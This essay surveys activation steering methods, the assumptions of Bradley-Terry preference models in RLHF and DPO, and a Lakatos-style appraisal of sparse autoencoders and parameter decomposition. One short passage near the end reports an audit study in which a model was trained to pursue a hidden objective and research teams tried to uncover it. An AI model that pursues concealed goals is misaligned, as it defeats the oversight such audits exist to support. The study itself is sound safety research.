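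On AxBench, there is clearer support for estimating the vector better and editing at more layers than for varying the edit by token. The value of editing in several steps remains uncertain, because the only large effect comes from a comparison that also changed the network's effective depth.

### A common test of 23 methods

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, removed many of the differences between papers by testing 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with the same 500 concepts and the same judge. They measured eleven side effects, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. At its best overall setting, the prompt steering replacement at all layers raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B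 model and 1.30 on the 9B model. The eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 11 per cent of their ranges on the 2B model and 12 per cent on the 9B model.

The flow did less well here than in the paper that introduced it. On English questions, it raised the concept rating by 1.06 on the 2B model, slightly more than prompting did (0.96), but it lowered the relevance rating by 0.67, while prompting lowered it by 0.11. On questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the flow kept only 43 per cent of its overall gain, the lowest figure among the 13 methods listed, while prompting kept all of its gain. This test gave the flow much less data to learn from, 500 concepts instead of nearly 16,000. The flow's flexibility alone probably does not explain the poor transfer, because a plain difference of means kept only 46 per cent of its gain.

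The study also includes two methods that isolate the effect of using a single step quite well. ODESteer learns a function that separates activations expressing a concept from those that do not, then moves the activation in the direction in which that function rises fastest, recalculating the direction after each small move. A second version uses the same function but makes only one move. Both versions are missing from the comparison across languages, which leaves out methods that gained less than 0.1 on English questions. ODESteer's edit adapts to the activation, takes several steps and varies between tokens, so its poor result is more evidence that relaxing these assumptions is not enough. The pair provides little evidence about the value of extra steps, since neither version worked well enough to show a difference.

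### Two further restrictions: one layer and a few models

The flow and the projected vector both edit a single layer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found signs that editing only one layer forces steering to use unnaturally large edits. They used function vectors, which average the output of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Adding a function vector to a prompt with scrambled examples can restore the model's ability to do the task.

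They chose two cases where steering worked well and compared the steering vectors with the change that correct examples naturally cause at the same layer. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Edits of natural size had almost no effect. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at that layer alone had less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying it in at every remaining layer. In these cases, the information the model uses seems to build up across layers, which fits the large gains Heyman and Vandeputte got from editing all layers. These results also mean that a successful edit need not recreate the activation the model would normally have.

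A result on two or three models may not hold for others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final word probabilities with those at an earlier layer. It clearly improved truthfulness scores on the first Llama model, which DoLa's developers had used, but made little or no difference on most of the others.

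Function vectors did not transfer reliably either. With default settings, they recovered 90 per cent of the performance that five worked examples give, but only for 20 per cent of model-task pairs. A long search for better settings raised the share of pairs to 52 per cent. The method assumes that a few attention heads carry the task. But in one Mistral model, the vector for naming capital cities had no effect until it used 128 heads, and the results kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues could not find a feature of the models that explained the differences. The flow's developers tested it on three models from two families, so its results may also depend on the model.

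### An experiment with eight cells

An experiment that separates the explanations would cross three choices. The edit either ignores the current activations (fixed) or depends on them (adaptive). It is either the same at every token (shared) or different (per-token). And it takes one step or several. This gives eight combinations, or cells:

| Edit | Tokens | Steps | Closest existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
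| Fixed | shared | one | difference of means |
| Fixed | shared | several | none needed: equals one step |
| Fixed | per-token | one | none among the methods above |
| Fixed | per-token | several | none needed: equals one step |
| Adaptive | shared | one | HyperSteer |
| Adaptive | shared | several | TruthFlow |
| Adaptive | per-token | one | prompt steering replacement |
| Adaptive | per-token | several | flow, ODESteer |

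Several fixed steps add up to a single fixed step, so two pairs of cells are identical by design, which leaves six different edits. If researchers train each cell in a pair separately, any difference between their scores shows how much scores vary between training runs.

All eight cells can use the same network u and differ only in its input, a:

- **Fixed and shared:** a is the same constant for every token.
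- **Fixed and per-token:** a is a learned vector for the kind of token, such as a comma or the first word of a sentence.
- **Adaptive and shared:** a is the average activation over the user's question.
- **Adaptive and per-token:** a is the token's own activation.

The network would have no self-attention, so that context from other tokens does not become a fourth difference between cells.

To make one step comparable with three, the network can run three times in both cases. The one-step edit uses the starting input a every time:

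change = (T/3) · [u(a, 0, c) + u(a, T/3, c) + u(a, 2T/3, c)]

The several-step version adds up the same three terms but, in the adaptive cells, updates *a* after each one. The single-step and several-step versions then have the same parameters and the same number of network runs, and differ only in whether the edit is recomputed between terms. Updating *a* still lets the network build more complicated functions, so a better result from the several-step version would show that recomputing is useful, but not that the path through activation space has any meaning.

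The cells also differ in flexibility even when their parameters match, because a network that always receives the same constant can produce only one vector per concept. As a control, researchers could shuffle the per-token edits among the positions of an answer. If the scores stay the same, it does not matter which token gets which edit. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another flow, which takes the token's position as a separate input. Giving that flow the same position for every token would show whether the input contributes anything.

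Every cell needs the same training answers, training objective and tuning budget. The difference of means and the projected vector can serve as reference points for the first cell. In Jin and colleagues' results, comparisons over 100 concepts had a standard error of about 0.02. With 500 concepts this would fall to about 0.01, small enough to detect a difference of 0.04. Several training runs per cell would show whether such a difference is larger than the variation between runs. The outcomes would favour different diagnoses:

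| Outcome | Diagnosis it favours |
|---|---|
| The trained fixed, shared edit does about as well as the most flexible one | earlier vectors were badly estimated |
| Per-token edits beat shared ones, with one step and with several | position invariance was costly |
| Several steps beat one in both adaptive pairs | the single step was costly |
| Adaptive edits beat fixed ones even when all tokens share the edit | the right vector depends on the text, against one part of linearity |
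| Only the adaptive, per-token edit with several steps does well | the assumptions cause trouble together, so relaxing one at a time hides it |
| All the edits lose clearly to prompting | a restriction they share, such as editing one layer, is to blame |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer may depend on the task. Heyman and Vandeputte gained little on AxBench by varying the strength between tokens, but on format instructions the same change took a model from following almost none to following more than half. Researchers who ran the eight cells only on AxBench could conclude that position invariance is harmless, and their steering would then fail on any instruction that depends on where in the text the model acts.

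## The same audit in alignment training: human preferences as a single score

Steering changes a model while it runs, but developers more often shape a chatbot's behaviour beforehand by training it on human preferences. Work on preference training also has a shared formula.

### How a comparison becomes a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

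P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The training loss is the average of −log P over the choices annotators made.

The most general alternative is a table with a separate probability for each pair of answers. Bradley-Terry is the special case that results from four restrictions:

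- **One score per answer:** a single number captures everything about an answer that affects people's choices.
- **Transitivity:** if most people prefer a to b and b to c, most prefer a to c. The formula even fixes the size of the majority. If 70 per cent prefer a to b and 70 per cent prefer b to c, 84 per cent must prefer a to c.
- **Only noise between annotators:** everyone has the same underlying scores, and disagreements are random errors.
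- **Independence from context:** an answer's score does not depend on the answer beside it, the annotator's circumstances or the instructions.

### From video clips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the formula to train simulated robots and to train agents to play Atari games. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess. They also adjusted the formula by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

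Language-model developers later applied the formula to written answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that neither the 2017 paper nor three prominent successors explained what the formula assumes about annotators. Much of what it implies about people therefore stayed tacit, though the equation itself was published. Its convenience probably helped it spread. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that formulas of this type often simplify derivations but impose a transitivity that real feedback may lack.

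Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model but keeps the formula. It defines the score through the chatbot itself:

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + a term shared by all answers to the prompt

Here π(a) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives answer a, π₀(a) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The shared term cancels in r(a) − r(b). DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry model and keeps all four assumptions.

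### Three groups and a cycle

Suppose three equal groups of annotators each rank three answers consistently:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds, and together they form a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce this. The leads of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Because the three pairs are symmetrical and the loss is convex, the best fit sets every lead to zero. The reward model then predicts one half for every pair:

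loss with equal scores = −log(1/2) = 0.693

A model free to predict two thirds for each pair would do better:

attainable loss = −(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637

More data does not close this gap, so the gap can serve as a diagnostic. With 100 comparisons of each pair, twice the total difference in loss is about 34. If Bradley-Terry were correct, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a similar check when ranking language models, but compares losses on held-out data so that the freer model gets no advantage just from having more parameters.

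The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer has the higher score, and it would hide the problem. If ties count as half right, the equal scores get 50 per cent, the same as if every annotator had tossed a coin. The figure doesn't show that 67 per cent was attainable. If such cycles made up a tenth of a large dataset, they would lower overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to careless annotators.

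The loss diagnostic can also miss disagreement between annotators. Suppose half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so equal scores fit perfectly, and the loss of 0.693 is the lowest attainable. The two groups disagree about every pair, but their pooled comparisons look as if everyone had chosen at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, whereas rankings of three or more answers can. Here, full rankings would reveal the two groups immediately, because only two of the six possible orders would appear.

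### What the scores average over

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. Every answer in the three-group example has the same Borda count, so the scores tie.

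The Borda count can differ from the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit from reading about it, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 but loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so it gets the lower score. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from them.

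Their alternative gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the distribution has a mean μ and a spread s:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. A measure called r² estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers and not from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. Since the researchers knew what they had hidden, this was a test with a known answer, and the method passed.

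The distributions also helped reduce errors on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. On these prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. The mean-and-spread model did so 30.5 per cent of the time when it compared averages, but only 20.3 per cent when it compared the low ends of the distributions, which penalises divisive answers. Comparing the low ends also reduced its accuracy at judging helpfulness, from 68.4 to 66.4 per cent.

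This version drops the assumption that disagreement is the same for every answer, but it still assumes transitivity. Under its formula, a beats b more than half the time exactly when a has the higher mean, so it cannot represent the three-group cycle either.

### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and traced most of the disagreement to taste or unclear prompts. Length was the most common cause. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14 per cent of the divided pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other.

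They then compared reward models on two tasks, predicting annotators' choices and picking out pairs that strongly divided them. The second score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. These are results for MultiPref:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Picking out divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 |
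| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| Mean and spread, every annotator's label | 0.664 | 0.615 |

The first and last models have nearly the same accuracy. Only the second column shows that the Bradley-Terry model cannot tell a divided pair from an agreed one. The comparison somewhat favors the distributional model, though, because that model also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred an answer. An earlier version that ignored this information scored 0.549 on divided pairs, with an accuracy of only 0.533.

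### Looking for cycles

Disagreement is common but does not always produce cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with three or more annotators, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. This is limited evidence against Bradley-Terry because the proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings from the Luce model, whose pairwise probabilities follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Small panels can therefore produce cyclic majorities by chance even when the formula is right, so a convincing test has to find more cycles than chance would produce.

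*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports such a test on seven language models. On each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items in every possible pair. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, a single set of scores with independent, identical noise implies that a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule by more than sampling noise could explain in nearly all cases, and still did so when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

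Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent rankings, as the three groups do. Such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, and human answers to the car dilemmas needed about 2.6 rankings. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, even though the controlled test had found violations there too. One model needed nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities, where only one order is correct, so extra rankings need not represent different values. Results also depend on the task. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found few violations when ten Llama models chose between gambles.

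There is much less evidence about the people who label training data. Finding no cycles in their preferences would not show that those preferences are transitive, because a small study can easily miss cycles, as Toyoda (2026) explains in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda reverses the usual test by making intransitivity the hypothesis to reject. With three answers in a clear order and observed majorities of 60 per cent, the test needs about 105 comparisons of each pair to reject intransitivity. According to Sun and colleagues, reward-model data typically include each answer in only one comparison. Transitivity can't be checked in such data because no three answers are all compared with one another, yet developers rely on it to infer the comparisons nobody made.

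### Replacing the score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a vector instead of a score. In the simplest case the vector has two coordinates, and the log-odds of preferring a to b are

s(a, b) = |a| |b| sin(angle from a to b)

If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.89, all three log-odds around the cycle equal 0.693. The model then predicts two-thirds majorities, and the loss falls to 0.637, the lowest attainable value. On a dataset built to contain cycles, this method was almost always right, while Bradley-Terry did about as well as guessing.

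The circle creates a new problem, because an answer beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it. No fourth answer could beat A, B and C, even if everybody preferred it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add the ordinary score back:

s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic part

With Gemma-2B-it as the base model, this improved results on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 1.23 per cent.

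Munos, Valko and colleagues also change the chatbot's goal in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They train a model to predict the preference between two answers directly, then look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time. For the three equal groups, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. If group 1 grows to 34 per cent and the others shrink to 33 per cent each, Bradley-Terry scores A slightly higher than B or C. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would then always answer A, although 66 per cent of people prefer C to A. The Nash solution changes only slightly, to 34 per cent A, 32 per cent B and 34 per cent C.

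On a summarisation task, their best version beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8 per cent of comparisons judged by a language model. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison was not fair, since the two methods learned from different kinds of preference model. Random mixing also has limited benefits. Each group gets its favourite answer a third of the time, so on average people get their favourite no more often than if the chatbot always answered A. A chatbot that could identify which group was asking could do much better, but it would need the context that pooled data leave out.

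Other researchers have tried teaching annotators to follow a particular preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), this training significantly changed how well people's choices fitted the model. Such training could make the data fit the preference model, but the chatbot's eventual users will not have had it.

### The case for keeping one score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that often works well. Christiano and colleagues' results support this. Their system learned most of the standard tasks they tried using feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions, and new behaviours such as a backflip using about an hour of human time. However, the annotators all had the same goal in those tasks.

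The single score also has theoretical defences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, then under mild conditions the scores still rank answers by average benefit. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so the exact logistic curve hardly matters. This is true when a developer picks the best of several answers, but less true of RLHF, which usually weighs the score against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so how far apart the scores are matters too.

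A single score can also be useful when preferences are known to be cyclic. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles in an AI judge's preferences made chatbot rankings depend on which chatbot served as the baseline. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results brought the rankings closer to human rankings.

Better data may matter more than a better formula. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that clear guidelines and verified labels substantially improved reward models on every benchmark it used, though it too asks whether one reward model can capture such varied preferences. The small gain from Huang and colleagues' cyclic term also suggests that data matters more, but benchmarks built around agreed right answers give a cyclic term little chance to help. A single score is therefore easiest to justify where people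 want the same thing and differ mainly through error, and hardest to justify for questions of length, tone and when to refuse, which often divided the annotators in *Diverging Preferences*.

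## Judging the repairs with Lakatos

Reward-model researchers patched the failures of Bradley-Terry with spreads, vectors and cyclic terms, and steering researchers patched those of the constant vector with flows and projections. Researchers can patch almost any failed assumption, so the existence of a patch is little evidence for the idea it protects. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that a good patch, unlike a bad one, leads to the discovery of facts that nobody expected.

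### The hard core and its protective belt

Lakatos was responding to Karl Popper, who held that scientists should reject a theory once its predictions fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, Lakatos objected that this rule would condemn some of the best science. Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implied that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Astronomers could not detect any shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, but they had accepted the theory long before then.

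Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core of theses that its researchers have decided not to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they may change, surrounds the core. The core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravitation, while the belt included assumptions about the number, masses and positions of the planets.

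The programme's negative heuristic is the rule against blaming the core when a prediction fails. Its positive heuristic is a set of hints about what to change in the belt instead, such as looking for an unseen planet when a planet's orbit doesn't match the prediction. Researchers thus settle Duhem's problem by decision rather than by evidence, which could protect a bad core forever.

Lakatos's safeguard was to judge changes to a programme by what they predict. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did return. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which predicted that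 the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. It happened in Russia instead, and Marxists explained the failed prediction afterwards.

Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a fact scientists already know can also count as new if nobody designed the core to explain it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades, but Einstein's theory still gets credit for explaining it because he had set out to solve other problems. The amendment matters in machine learning because researchers usually design a repair to fix a failure they have already seen, and a repair that removes only that failure earns no credit.

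### An appraisal in four steps

These definitions suggest a procedure:

1. Write down the core theses as sentences that could be false.
2. List the anomalies and repairs, with dates.
3. For each repair, record what it predicted beyond the anomaly it was meant to remove, whether anyone stated the prediction before checking it, and whether it came true.
4. Do the same for rival programmes, and compare.

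The third step is the hardest, because a paper that reports both a prediction and its confirmation rarely shows which came first. The evidence is better when the prediction appears in one publication and the test in a later one.

### The anomalies of sparse autoencoders

A first attempt at stating the core of the SAE programme might consist of three theses: each activation is a sum of a few features, every feature is a direction, and training for sparsity recovers the features the network uses. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey's June 2025 post, lists the anomalies that had built up against these theses. The sparsity penalty causes two of the anomalies.

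One is shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with true strength a. The SAE chooses the strength f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so with a = 3 and λ = 1, the SAE reports 2.5. It underestimates every active feature because a smaller f costs less.

The other is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose "bird" and "penguin" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a sentence about penguins activates both. If an SAE has one feature for each concept, the penalty applies to a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. If the penguin feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it gives the same reconstruction alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The bird feature then stays off for penguins, and a researcher who uses it to find sentences about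 birds will miss the ones about penguins without any warning.

The table adds the other main anomalies. The years in the first column are those of the papers that drew attention to each one.

| Year | Anomaly | Repair | What the repair predicted beyond the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Splitting: in a larger dictionary, one feature becomes several | Nested dictionaries (2025) | Better scores for picking out and removing concepts; confirmed |
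| 2024 | Shrinkage | New activation rules, including TopK and JumpReLU (2024) | Nothing about language models |
| 2024 | Absorption | Nested dictionaries (2025) | The same as for splitting |
| 2024 | Features with several dimensions, such as the weekday circle | Curved concepts (2026) | A curve fitted to some stages of a concept fits the later ones; confirmed in an image model |
| 2025 | Features persist from token to token, but the loss treats tokens as independent | Using information from earlier tokens (2025–26) | Earlier features help to correct later errors, but only within one document; confirmed |
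| 2025 | Missing and non-atomic features | Giving up the idea of one correct dictionary | Nothing; the claim is weaker |
| 2025 | Poor results on practical tasks | Using SAEs only to suggest hypotheses | Nothing; the claim is weaker |

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which discourages the SAE from breaking up its general features. They deserve some credit for their better scores, but less now that Chanin has found that one of the standard tests of concept removal can give worse SAEs higher scores.

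The repair for shrinkage deserves the least credit, because shrinkage comes from the penalty researchers chose for SAEs, not from language models. Lakatos called this pattern a degenerating problem-shift, a term he first applied to the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap had set out to show how evidence partly confirms scientific theories. In Lakatos's view, he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn, and many of the problems he solved were created by his own approach.

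SAE researchers can fairly reply that Copernicans also spent a long time improving their instruments, and that better telescopes eventually revealed the shift their theory predicted. Work on an instrument can belong to a progressive programme if the improved instrument then finds something. By that standard, it was reasonable to develop the new activation rules, but they have to be judged by what researchers discovered with them.

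### Two results that changed the claims

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's own features. Larger SAEs found features that small ones missed, which suggested making dictionaries bigger. But when the team trained a second SAE on a large SAE's directions, many of those directions turned out to be combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small dictionaries are incomplete, large ones contain features that are not basic, and no size in between is obviously right.

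Researchers can accommodate this by accepting Williams and colleagues' point that a network may have no single correct decomposition. That may well be true, but it predicts less than the original thesis did. Lakatos described a similar retreat in mathematics. A formula that relates the corners, edges and faces of solid shapes fails for a picture frame, which has a hole. Mathematicians can save the formula by restricting it to shapes without holes, but this also excludes some shapes for which it was right.

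Smith and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, ran a practical test of whether SAE features would make better detectors of harmful requests than ordinary linear probes, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of request. The probes did better. Sharkey thinks this result finally caused a crisis in the field. The interpretability researcher agarriga reports in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the DeepMind team then stopped working on SAEs and turned to probes.

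The comparison with probes is limited because only a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Some researchers now use SAEs to get initial ideas about a model, which they then test by other means. The claim that SAEs are useful for this is modest and plausible, but it is also compatible with nearly every failure in the table.

The anomalies remained in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists splitting and absorption among the failure modes of SAEs, along with features that never activate, duplicate features and dictionaries that change when researchers retrain with a different random start. Comparisons with random baselines have also made some of the programme's earlier scores look less impressive.

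### What researchers found with SAEs

The best case for the programme comes from attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on the way to an output. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, made these graphs for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They expected the model to write rhyming verse without planning ahead, but found that features for possible rhymes were active before it began the rhyming line. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

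The finding that a language model plans its rhymes was surprising, and an intervention supported it. But the programme's core theses did not imply it, and the researchers had expected the opposite. Newton's theory predicted the return of Halley's comet, whereas a new instrument happened to reveal the planned rhyme. The core theses did imply the result of the intervention, since removing a planned word should change the line. That result is a real success for the programme, though a smaller one than predicting the planning would have been.

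Attribution graphs also contain a sensible kind of repair, one that shows researchers where their method fails. SAEs still explain only about 80 per cent of the variance in activations, according to agarriga, so researchers add an "error node" that holds whatever the dictionary missed. The graph explains an output fairly well if most of the influence on that output passes through ordinary features, but not if much of it passes through the error node.

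Evidence from model audits is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. They could use SAEs but could also search the model's training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

SAEs have even supplied evidence against part of the core, because Engels and colleagues used them to find the weekday circle.

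### A crisis and a possible successor

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey applies Thomas Kuhn's account of science to interpretability. Kuhn described long periods of normal science, a crisis as unsolved anomalies pile up, and then a shift to a new paradigm. Sharkey divides the field's history into waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied individual neurons, until neurons with mixed responses became a problem. The second began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, and SAEs soon became its main tool. Sharkey calls his account subjective, and he has a stake in it because he is developing a possible successor to the second wave.

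That successor is parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey argues that mechanisms are more fundamental than features, and defines a feature as whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. On this view, researchers should find the mechanisms first.

The most developed version is in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

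W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ

Given an activation x, a component computes the number v · x and outputs the vector u multiplied by that number. A second network learns how important each component is for each token. The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible being important for any one token. They are also trained so that switching off the unimportant ones, in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most.

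This last requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged. A misleading decomposition might replace it with three specialised components, one each for activations at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. For the activation (1, 0), the first component alone gives the right output. Turning on the supposedly unimportant second component as well adds (0.25, 0.43). The output becomes (1.25, 0.43), which is too long and points the wrong way, so the decomposition fails the test.

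### How the successor has done since 2025

Some predictions in Sharkey's 2025 post can be checked against a later paper. He predicted that parameter decomposition could probably avoid splitting. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, allowing half, one, two and four times the number of components in their main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size.

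The prediction came true, but Sharkey's reason for it was incomplete. He relied on the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe a useless decomposition that also meets it, with one invented component for each training example and a last component to make up the difference. They attribute the result to the ablation test. They had also designed the method to avoid splitting, so under Zahar's rule the success counts only partly in the method's favor. It counts at all because the rival methods gave no reason to expect the number to level off.

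Sharkey also expected the approach to describe behaviours spread over several attention heads as single mechanisms, a problem SAE researchers had only partly solved. Bushnaq and colleagues found one component involved in looking back at recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to those tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly, while removing other components of the same matrix had no distinguishable effect. This ablation is better evidence for Sharkey's expectation than the component's spread across heads, which is weak evidence because components can span all the heads in a layer by construction.

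Other results are less encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues' method balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders when each used its usual training objective, but the advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives. With only the important components switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. An adversarial search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components changed the output moderately after 20 steps, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and by 40.2 after 320 steps.

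The new programme has also met the problem that hurt the old one: a simple supervised method did better when it had enough labelled data, as with Smith and colleagues' probes. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote a single component so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, and compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way of training a small addition to a model's weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused fewer unwanted changes than the manual edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say they deliberately picked a favourable case.

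### How different is it?

Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, replaced "parameters" with "activations" in parts of it and found that the argument read much the same. He asked why decomposing parameters should be so different from decomposing activations. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that it naturally resembles the approach whose anomalies it was meant to solve.

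Later work gives Shai's objection some support. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) grounds the components in activation space, so that each one reads along one direction and writes along another. In its notation, the amount that component c writes at token t is

g(t, c) × (v · x)

where g is the component's importance and can depend on the whole text. The direction it writes in never changes. This resembles Heyman and Vandeputte's steering edit, which keeps one direction and varies the strength by token. Parameter decomposition therefore relaxes position invariance but keeps a linear read-out and a fixed direction inside each component. A mechanism with several dimensions needs several components, and researchers have to decide which ones belong together.

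Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers explained many components but had one large, complicated one left over. Sharkey's point that no mechanism can be missing would then mean little. Bushnaq and colleagues do have such a remainder, which acts like the error node in an attribution graph. They train it to be small. When they remove it and keep every other component on, the model still performs as well as the original did after 82 per cent of its training.

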